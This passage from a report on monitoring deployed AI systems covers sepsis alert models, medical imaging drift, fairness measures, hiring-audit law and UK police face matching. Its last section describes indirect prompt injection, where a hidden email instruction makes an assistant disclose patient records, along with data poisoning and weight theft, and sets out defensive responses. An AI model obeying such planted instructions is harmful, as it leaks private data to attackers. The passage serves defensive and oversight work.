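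The check was also slow. It covered hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and the results came out in June 2021, 20 months after the last stay.

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

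They did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Pausing the alerts may still have been sensible, because even correct alerts are disruptive when staff are overstretched. Hospitals had also designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections. But the trigger was the nurses' workload, and nobody had shown that the model was making more mistakes.

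A control chart might have flagged the problem sooner than the nurses did. In the eight weeks before the first case, an average of 9.0% of patients had an alert each day, with a three-sigma limit of about 10.3% based on the variation between weeks. The share reached 10.6% in the second week of the outbreak, one or two weeks before Michigan's pause. A chart of the number of alerts would have crossed its limit only in the fourth week, because the number of patients fell as the share with alerts rose. These figures combine 24 hospitals, so a chart for one hospital would have been noisier. A control chart also could not have shown whether the alerts were wrong.

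In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems while the first version kept running in the background. The second version did better than the first at every site.

All four systems had used the first version for alerts until they switched. Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024, immediately after the switch, so the hospital must have resumed the old alerts after the 2020 pause. It replaced the model more than three years after its own researchers had published the poor results. Over 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. One possible reason is that hospitals whose staff rely on alerts prefer a weak model to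 none. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Even the better version needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

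A model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate it once per stay or repeatedly during the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. The evaluation by stay used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay, and the AUC was 0.86. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62.

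Counting by stay makes the model look better because it ignores false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. Counting by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences, though the result depends on the time window chosen. If a hospital measured its baseline by stay and later results by prediction, performance would appear to collapse even if nothing had changed.

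| Version and setting | Unit of evaluation | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | Hospital stay | 0.63 | 12% |
| First version, four health systems, 2023–25 | Hospital visit | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Second version, the same four systems | Hospital visit | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Second version, Tufts, 2024 | Hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Second version, Tufts, 2024 | Prediction | 0.62 | 4% |

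To reduce the many false alarms, Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about the same patient for a few hours. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, because patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm that then blocks a later, timely alert. A hospital that silences alerts should therefore check afterwards how many cases it catches in time, as it would after any other fix.

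### Chest X-rays that changed while accuracy held

The rise in sepsis alerts was a change in the model's outputs. COVID-19 also changed the inputs of other medical models, which let researchers test whether input drift predicts harm. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) replayed 239,235 chest X-rays through a classifier that detects 14 findings. The X-rays were taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. When the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, a drift detector that compared both the images and the classifier's outputs with earlier ones raised an alarm after some delay, but the classifier's average AUC barely changed.

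This is limited evidence that even large input drift can be harmless, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it could not lower the classifier's score. A hospital that used the classifier to pick out normal X-rays might still have had a serious problem. Software produced the labels from the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such labels less reliable too. In experiments with artificial drift, scores for individual findings changed more than the overall AUC, so the average hid some changes.

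The detector was not very sensitive to gradual changes. Kore and colleagues increased the share of male patients, and with samples of 500 images the detector never came close to raising an alarm. With 4,000 images, it raised one when they replaced 40% of the sample with male patients. A small hospital could need months to collect that many X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between groups. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took 30% more patients over 65 to do the same, and the researchers could not explain why.

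Their strongest argument for monitoring inputs is that the samples hospitals use to measure accuracy can stop matching their patients. Suppose a model makes errors on 8% of men and 20% of women, and each month a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women because that was once its mix of patients. It will measure an error rate of about 9%. If the mix reverses, the true rate will rise to about 19%, but the monthly check will still show about 9%. By monitoring inputs, the hospital would detect the change and know to update its sample.

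*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows how an alarm can be statistically correct but irrelevant. The researchers' two chest X-ray classifiers summarise each image as 1,024 numbers, then combine these into scores for five findings. Changes to the 1,024 numbers can cancel out, leaving all five scores the same. When the researchers made six such changes, a monitor tracking the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm every time, while one tracking the scores never did.

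The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the score monitor in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability was the best signal of how much the accuracy of the probabilities would fall, but the internal monitor was best at predicting losses in ranking. An organisation therefore has to decide which kind of harm it wants to detect before choosing a monitor. Both classifiers had failed the quality standard that the researchers set in advance, so the results may not carry over to better models.

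Both studies support the earlier advice to treat input drift as a reason to obtain labels, not to retrain.

### Live monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

The X-ray experiments used stored images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes live monitoring of 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, built for its own radiologists. The algorithms do tasks such as outlining organs and cleaning up images, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Before systematic monitoring began in spring 2024, the team often learned of a problem when a radiologist reported a missing result.

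The team bases its limits for usage on data collected before the current calendar year, and its limits for patients' characteristics and scanner settings on the data used to develop each algorithm. Staff also get an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside the range seen before.

Staff noticed from a weekly email of run counts and from control charts that two algorithms had stopped running. One maps nerve pathways in the brain. Someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the software no longer sent them to the algorithm. Staff ran it by hand on request until they had updated the routing rules. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy and stopped receiving images after the hospital's technical systems changed. The team retired it because another model was already available.

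Both algorithms usually ran about 30 times a week, so a week with no runs was clearly not due to chance. The least-used algorithm averages three runs a week, so by chance alone it would have no runs in about one week out of 20.

A third alert came when radiologists seemed to be reviewing far more results than expected from an algorithm that measures body composition. One new user had been opening these results by mistake while looking for another algorithm's, so the team improved its training materials. Usage alerts can therefore reveal problems in how people use a system even when the model is working correctly.

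The slowest detection involved an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. When it failed on a scan, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported many of the failures, but each looked like a separate problem. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% because it included the earlier, better months. It became clear only at the annual review that new CT scanners were producing larger images with thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. Some jobs ran for over an hour before failing.

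The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm, which was a correction, and developed a new model that could handle them, which was corrective action. A cumulative chart of failures, like the one described earlier for the hospital, would probably have shown the trend sooner, but finding the cause still required someone to compare the failed scans with the successful ones.

Almost all the problems that Cook and colleagues report catching were algorithms failing to run or being misused, not declines in accuracy. These problems are easier to find because detecting them requires no labels. For three algorithms, the team can also measure accuracy by comparing the output with outlines that specialists have corrected. They do not report how many alarms there were or how many were false, so another hospital could not use their experience to estimate the workload.

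### How many organisations monitor at all

In a 2024 American Hospital Association survey, 82% of US hospitals using predictive AI reported evaluating models for accuracy, 74% reported evaluating them for bias, and 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after putting them into use. Only 58% reported evaluating or monitoring all or most of their models after putting them into use. The US health department's technology policy office published the results (ASTP, 2025).

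These figures probably overstate continuous monitoring, because a hospital that evaluated a model only once after installing it could answer yes. ASTP also reports that 18% of hospitals did not know whether they monitored their models after installation. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so an alarm at one of the hospitals that did not know would be unlikely to reach someone ready to act on it.

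The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* summarises an earlier analysis, by Paige Nong and colleagues, of the 2023 edition of the same survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. ASTP's figures for the same year are higher, at 80% and 73%, probably because they include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Counting only hospitals that had checked all or most of them lowers ASTP's figures to 63% and 44%, almost the same as Nong's.

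Checks were more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong and colleagues listed cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody required checks among the possible reasons for skipping them.

Radiology departments often rely on manual checks. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the US and Europe in 2024. The most common method was to go back and compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports. Automated and statistical methods were much rarer, and most of the projects were not yet fully in use. Chow and colleagues sought out radiologists interested in AI, so practice elsewhere may be even less developed.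 They also cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

Comparing the AI's answer with the radiologist's report is inexpensive because the report already exists. But if the radiologist saw the AI's answer first, the two may agree because the AI influenced the radiologist. If AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, there is no second report to compare, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual audits of disagreements are no longer possible. An organisation that gives AI more autonomy therefore has to pay for labels that radiologists' routine reports used to provide.

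The NIST workshops, held in April and May 2025, help explain why monitoring is patchy. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Participants said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and that organisations lacked reliable labels and a plan for responding to an anomaly. Specialised measures for each use also made it harder to build general tools.

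Incentives were another obstacle. One participant said that developers would not build monitoring features unless customers were willing to pay for them, and others described pressure to release products quickly. Participants also said organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, particularly for agents that work on long tasks. Rao and colleagues did not measure how common each problem was, so the workshops explain the survey results but don't show which obstacle matters most.

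### The cases nobody measured

Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to find. Published reports of declining AI performance have the same weakness. Michigan and Mayo have researchers who can evaluate a model and write up what they find. If a model fails at a hospital that never checks it, no one publishes a study of the failure. A hospital that checks and finds nothing wrong has little reason to publish either. The known cases therefore can't show how often deployed models get worse.

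Hospitals where performance has not been measured may not do worse than the others, even though they have less money and often buy models designed for other patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version of the sepsis model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The second version was also weaker at the two sites that treated only complex cases. A small community hospital that has never tested the model might therefore get better results from it than Michigan did.

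### When treatment changes the answer

Even a hospital that measures carefully can misjudge a model, because staff act on its alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent sepsis in 20. The records then show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, so the model's precision appears to be 20% rather than 40%, and it would appear even lower if treatment had prevented more cases.

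This could set off a performance alarm just after a hospital has improved its care. Retraining would then be dangerous, because the new model would learn from the records that patients like those 20 are at low risk. If it stopped flagging them, doctors would treat them later and some would develop sepsis. Before retraining, investigators should check whether treatment of flagged patients has changed.

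Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the study of the sepsis model's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason, and the prediction would then count as correct. Because only the second version's alerts reached staff, this could also exaggerate its advantage over the first.

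Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the new alerts did not lead to many extra diagnoses. But the first version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so the comparison can't rule out that both versions led to extra diagnoses.

The cleanest solution is to run a model with its scores hidden from staff, as Tufts did. A hospital can do this before launch, but it is much harder once doctors depend on the alerts. Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.86 per stay under these conditions, which is within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 from the four live sites. Any inflation at those sites was therefore probably modest, although the patients and methods differed and the Tufts model had no local tuning.

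## Bias found after deployment

An overall error rate can hide a decline in performance for only one group of people, so the hypothetical hospital has to measure the error rate for each group separately. It also has to decide which difference between groups counts as bias, because the usual measures of bias often give conflicting results for the same system.

### Three measures that disagree

Suppose the hospital adds up ten weeks of confirmed outcomes and finds that minority patients needed urgent review less often than other patients, perhaps because they are younger on average.

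| Ten weeks of cases | Minority patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 500 | 4,500 |
| Needed urgent review | 50 | 1,200 |
| Of these, missed by the model | 4 | 96 |
| Did not need urgent review | 450 | 3,300 |
| Of these, needlessly flagged | 36 | 264 |
| All flagged patients | 82 | 1,368 |

The selection-rate ratio compares how often the model picks people from each group, whether or not it is right to pick them:

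selection-rate ratio = (82 / 500) / (1,368 / 4,500) = 16.4% / 30.4% = 0.54

Under the four-fifths rule from US employment law, a selection rate for one group that is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate is a sign that the selection method may discriminate. The hospital's model clearly fails this test. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists the rule among the numerical measures that guide bias audits, along with the thresholds in the auditing tool Aequitas.

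Error rates give the opposite answer:

false negative rate = missed patients / patients who needed urgent review

false positive rate = needless flags / patients who did not need urgent review

The two fractions are 4/50 and 36/450 for minority patients, and 96/1,200 and 264/3,300 for the others. All four equal 8%, so the model treats the groups alike by this measure.

Calibration by group checks whether a risk score means the same thing for every group. Suppose the model gives every flagged patient an 80% risk. Among flagged minority patients, only 46 of 82 (56%) needed urgent review, so the score overstates their risk. Among the other flagged patients, 81% needed it, so the score is about right for them.

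The disagreement isn't peculiar to these numbers. If b is the share of a group that needs urgent review, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

Two groups with the same m and f but different values of b get different results, unless the model never raises a needless flag. If the hospital made all three measures triggers, at least one would fire as long as the groups' needs differed.

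Adjusting the model to satisfy the wrong fairness measure could also make care worse. To raise the selection-rate ratio to 0.8, the hospital would have to flag 40 more minority patients for review. The model missed only four who needed it, so at least 36 of the new flags would go to patients who didn't. The false positive rate for minority patients would double to 16%.

The selection-rate ratio remains popular because it needs no labels. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) gives this as a reason a law might choose it, and employers rarely find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. But the paper also warns that equal selection rates do not show that a model judges qualifications accurately. If a hiring tool picks the best 30% of men for interview and a random 30% of women, the ratio is 1, although many of the strongest women are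 rejected.

The false negative rate is the most sensible of these triggers for the hospital, because missing an urgent patient is the worst mistake. It is also the hardest of them to measure in a small group.

### When a group is small

The hospital's control chart for all patients covers 500 cases a week. With a baseline error rate of 8%, its three-sigma limit is 11.6%. The chart for minority patients covers only 50 cases a week, so the same formula gives a limit of 19.5%. That chart therefore triggers an alarm only when there are at least ten errors in a week, compared with the usual four. If the error rate for minority patients rose to 12%, the alarm would take about 14 weeks on average. The same rise across all patients would trigger an alarm in less than two weeks on average.

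The hospital could lower the limit to two sigma, combine several weeks of data before judging, or use a CUSUM, the running total of excess errors described earlier. The table compares these options using exact probabilities, because the normal approximation is poor for such small counts.

| Rule for 50 cases a week, baseline 8% | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a rise to 12% | Average weeks to detect a rise to 16% |
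|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more errors in a week (three sigma) | 177 | 14 | 3.7 |
| 8 or more errors in a week (two sigma) | 23 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 25 or more errors in a four-week block | 225 | 9 | 4.3 |
| CUSUM that subtracts 5 a week and fires at 8 | about 230 | 8 | about 3 |

Pooling four weeks of data detects the smaller rise sooner than the weekly three-sigma chart and gives fewer false alarms, but it is slower to detect a doubling because the hospital must wait for the block to end. The CUSUM is better than both. The two-sigma limit is the fastest, and one false alarm in 23 weeks is bearable for a single group. But with ten groups of this size, the hospital would investigate a false alarm about every two weeks.

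The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas is less suitable for small groups because it needs a large baseline sample to be sensitive. The hospital would need 20 weeks to collect even 1,000 minority cases.

None of these rules is very good at detecting a rise in missed patients. Only about five minority patients a week need urgent review, and the model ordinarily misses four of them over ten weeks. If the miss rate doubled, it would miss about eight, but even at the ordinary rate, chance would produce eight or more misses in about one ten-week period out of 23. Having doctors read a random sample of unflagged records wouldn't help much, because most of those patients don't need urgent review. The hospital would do better to combine its count with those of other hospitals that use the same model.

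A chart that compares a group with its own past also can't reveal a gap that was there from the start. If the error rate for minority patients had been 12% when the hospital set its baseline, 12% would look normal on the chart. So the hospital also needs to compare the groups with each other. A gap of four percentage points would not stand out after one week, when the standard error of the difference is about four points, but it would after ten weeks, when the standard error is about 1.3 points.

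### Permission to use sensitive data

To measure errors among minority patients, the hospital has to know which patients belong to a minority. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced that exception with a wider one, Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models. They reasoned that a deployer's actions can cause bias, and that bias can also arise in systems that are not high-risk, such as a tool that scores applications for public permits.

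Article 4a applies only where using the data is strictly necessary, and it sets six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms;
- it controls and documents who has access;
- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
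- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

Two of these conditions make monitoring harder. Hospitals relying on Article 4a can't pool individual patient records to make small groups larger, because no other party may access the data. Each could count the errors in its own groups and share only the totals, which would be enough for a CUSUM, although very small totals might still identify someone. The deletion rule is a problem after a repair because the hospital needs several months of new data to check that the gap has closed. It should not regard the bias as corrected until that check is complete.

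Article 4a also states that its wider permission does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias under Article 10, but that part of the Act has been postponed. For now, a hospital can choose not to measure a gap without breaching Article 4a.

### New York's audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the auditor must calculate selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the rules leave open how to interpret them. An employer can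 therefore publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the ratio might be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

The law's measure can also miss a gap between groups. For tools that score candidates, the city first proposed comparing each group's average score, then switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the overall median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither version can reliably detect bias, because both ignore differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' shares is 1, which indicates no gap. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men, an employer that interviews only the top 20 candidates will interview no women.

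For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. That discretion may also explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, since an employer that got a bad result could decide that its tool wasn't covered and publish nothing. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it doesn't clearly define which tools it covers.

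The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. City officials had found one case of non-compliance in the published audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. But the fines are for breaking the rules on audits and notices, so stricter enforcement would lead employers to publish more ratios without requiring them to act on bad ones.

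### Police face matching in the UK

For about a month, British police acted to address a measured bias in their face-matching software. The Police National Database holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. The software compares an image of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with these photographs and returns possible matches. Raising the face-match threshold makes the software return only closer likenesses.

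The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software, made by Cognitec, at several thresholds. The laboratory used images of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in the database and 3,914 without it, so any match in the second set was false.

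| Face-match threshold | True match found, all volunteers | True match found, Black men | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The size of the bias depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman, a difference of ten percentage points. At 0.70 it was only about five times as likely, but the difference was 57 points. A trigger based on the ratio would therefore favour 0.70, even though that threshold produces far more false matches for everyone. At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but a gap in true matches appears, with the software finding 83% of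 Black men and 99% of Asian men. On these images, 0.85 looks like a good compromise.

The laboratory accepts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or unimportant in practice. Accepting a system on statistical insignificance alone is risky, because a small test can miss a large gap. At 0.85 the laboratory considered the differences in false matches too small to assess. It also made many comparisons, which increases the risk of finding a gap that is due to chance. After a simple correction for the dozen main tests, the overall gap in false matches between women and men (p = 0.025) would no longer be statistically significant, but the gap between white people and the other two ethnic groups (p < 0.001) would be.

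A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the image. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of police arrests. Black women would make up 9% of these people, although they are 1% of those arrested in the figures the laboratory used.

*Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Jones (2026), dates the first findings to March 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were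 losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

The fall from 56% to 14% is a weak measure of what the police lost, because false matches also count as leads. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of true matches by only seven percentage points. The loss in police use was probably larger, because real images are often blurred or badly lit, but the figures Wilding and Boffey quote do not separate correct leads from wrong ones. The council and the Home Office have refused to disclose the threshold in use. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests that it is about 0.80 or lower, because it puts the rate of true matches at the operational setting above 99%, and only thresholds in that range reach that rate on the laboratory's images.

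The public learned of the findings only in December 2025, when the government published them, 21 months after the Home Office first received them. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it until the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. Two police and crime commissioners, speaking for their national association, the APCC, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

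The official response relied mainly on human checks. Trained users and investigators must check every possible match and look for other evidence, and the police reissued the training and guidance for this. But the government itself points out that these checks predate the test, so they can hardly count as corrective action for what the test found. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the checks were unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) recounts that some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence, and some did too little to confirm a match before acting. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

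Replacing the software would come closer to removing the cause. In March 2026 Jones told Parliament that the laboratory had tested a new algorithm and that it could run at settings with no statistically significant bias. According to the same answer, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the chiefs' council, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. If that arrangement continues, the new software's fairness will depend on a setting chosen by the police, who want the leads. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog, which could at least require the police to disclose that setting.

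### Two systems that stopped

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a system it built to select welfare applications for investigation by its staff. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model used 15 data points. The city analysed it for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality before a live pilot, and planned to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents.

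MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had judged real applicants. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of their findings, Amsterdam had revised the model after tests before the pilot revealed bias. Some biases remained in live use, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. The case shows why a repair needs to be checked on live cases. Because the city had also found that the model was still not effective, the case is not evidence that a city would give up a useful system because of bias alone. The decision was also easier for Amsterdam than for the British police, since a pilot has an end date and the city's staff did not yet depend on the results.

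Essex Police paused its regular use of live facial recognition, which scanned passers-by for people on a watchlist, after identifying possible risks of inaccuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports 77 deployments, the last on 26 August 2025. Campaigners had pointed out that the force took its supposedly fair threshold from a test of another company's software, though it is unclear whether their criticism prompted the pause.

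Two evaluations followed. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software found 89% of people on the watchlist. Differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant, though the rates ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men. When Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past the police cameras, the software recognised only 50.7% of them at the same threshold, and it was better at recognising men and Black participants. A system can therefore pass a laboratory test but perform differently in the street. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by who is on the watchlist.

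### Correct first or investigate first

One argument for correcting a system as soon as a statistical gap appears is that investigations take time. The British police were still using the biased software more than two and a half years after the first findings. Correction can begin before anyone knows the cause of the gap. For example, raising the threshold takes effect immediately. If the gap triggers only an investigation, the work often falls to people employed by the organisation that benefits from the system, who have little reason to hurry.

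The argument for investigating first is that the obvious correction may not fix the cause of a gap. The gap may be due to chance, especially in a small group, or to a real difference in need, as with the hospital's selection-rate ratio of 0.54. Correcting that ratio would give minority patients dozens of needless reviews and find at most four urgent cases. Corrections can also harm third parties. Some of the leads the police lost would have identified dangerous people, whose victims may belong to the same minorities. In hiring, the simplest correction may be illegal, because US law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. The Council on Criminal Justice takes this more cautious approach in its assessment template. Under the template, a finding of bias triggers a full reassessment but does not by itself require an agency to stop using the system.

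The response should depend on which measure shows the gap. A gap in selection rates alone justifies an investigation, preferably with a deadline, because it doesn't show that the model makes more mistakes about one group. A gap in error rates that is too large for chance does show this, whatever the reason, so it justifies a temporary correction during the investigation if a practical one is available. In the hospital, the small number of minority patients makes bias hard to detect, but it also means a doctor could reread the records of all those the model didn't flag, about 42 a week. Rereading every unflagged record would mean about 355 a week.

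Ending a temporary correction should require evidence too. The police council gave up the higher threshold because it produced fewer leads. A rule written beforehand could have kept the threshold in place until someone had sampled the lost leads and counted how many pointed to the right person.

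## Security incidents and newly found weaknesses

Triggers for declining performance and bias mostly depend on counting enough cases to rule out chance. Security is different because an attacker can repeat a method that works. Suppose the invented hospital also gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email and patient records, and that an email with a hidden instruction makes the assistant disclose a record one time in 100. An attacker who sends 500 such emails has a 99% chance of at least one success and would get five disclosures on average. If the assistant handles 100,000 requests a week, five disclosures would raise that week's error rate by 0.005 percentage points, far too little for a control chart to detect.

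One credible report can therefore be enough to start corrective action. The provider can check a report's credibility by trying to reproduce the problem, but a few failed attempts do not refute the report, because a generative model's answers vary. If an attack works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and a tester needs 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

A security incident is an attack on the AI system or the discovery of a weakness that would allow one. An AI agent that enters someone else's system without permission causes a safety incident instead.

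### What reveals an attack, and what to do first

An assistant that reads email, documents or web pages may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The first evidence is often a report from a researcher who looked for the weakness. An organisation's own logs may also show the assistant opening files unrelated to the user's request or sending data to an unfamiliar address. Ordinary security tools can miss such attacks. In ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), Thailand's cybersecurity agency gave this warning about one weakness. A sensible first response is to stop the assistant from reading outside content or from sending anything out, whichever disrupts less work.

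Poisoned training data are examples that an attacker has altered or added so that the model learns something false. A poisoned model may behave normally except on the inputs the attacker chose, so its average accuracy can stay the same. Unexplained edits to the data, or files that no longer match a stored fingerprint, are better evidence of poisoning. The UK government's voluntary code for AI security prioritises monitoring AI assets and data integrity, according to AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The organisation should stop retraining, return to a version trained before the tampering, and keep the suspect data for investigators. If nobody knows when the tampering began, the organisation cannot be sure that any earlier version is clean and may have to suspend the model.

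A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who steals them can run a copy without the provider's filters. Signs of theft include unusual access to the storage system, a large unexplained transfer, or a copy that turns up elsewhere. The provider can cancel the stolen passwords and close the route the thief used, but it can't recall the copy. Switching off the provider's own service would usually achieve little, because the theft doesn't change how that service works. But the thief can study the copy for weaknesses that the live model shares, so the provider should watch for new attacks on it.

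Users often discover data leaks by seeing someone else's conversation or finding private information online. The provider should disable the feature responsible, preserve the logs before the system deletes them, and identify whose data was leaked. If the leak involves personal data, EU data protection law usually gives the organisation that controls the data 72 hours to notify the regulator. If the model learned the information from its training data, the provider may also need to retrain it, since disabling the feature would not remove the information from the model.

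An attacker can get into a system through a compromised supplier even if the system's own provider has made no mistake. The supplier might provide the model, a software library, a data feed or a connection to another service. Signs of a compromise include a warning from the supplier, a file whose digital signature has changed, and software that starts contacting unfamiliar addresses. The first response is to disconnect the component or return to the last verified version, and to replace any passwords or keys the supplier held. An organisation can do this quickly only if it already has a list of the systems that use each component.

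### EchoLeak, from discovery to repair

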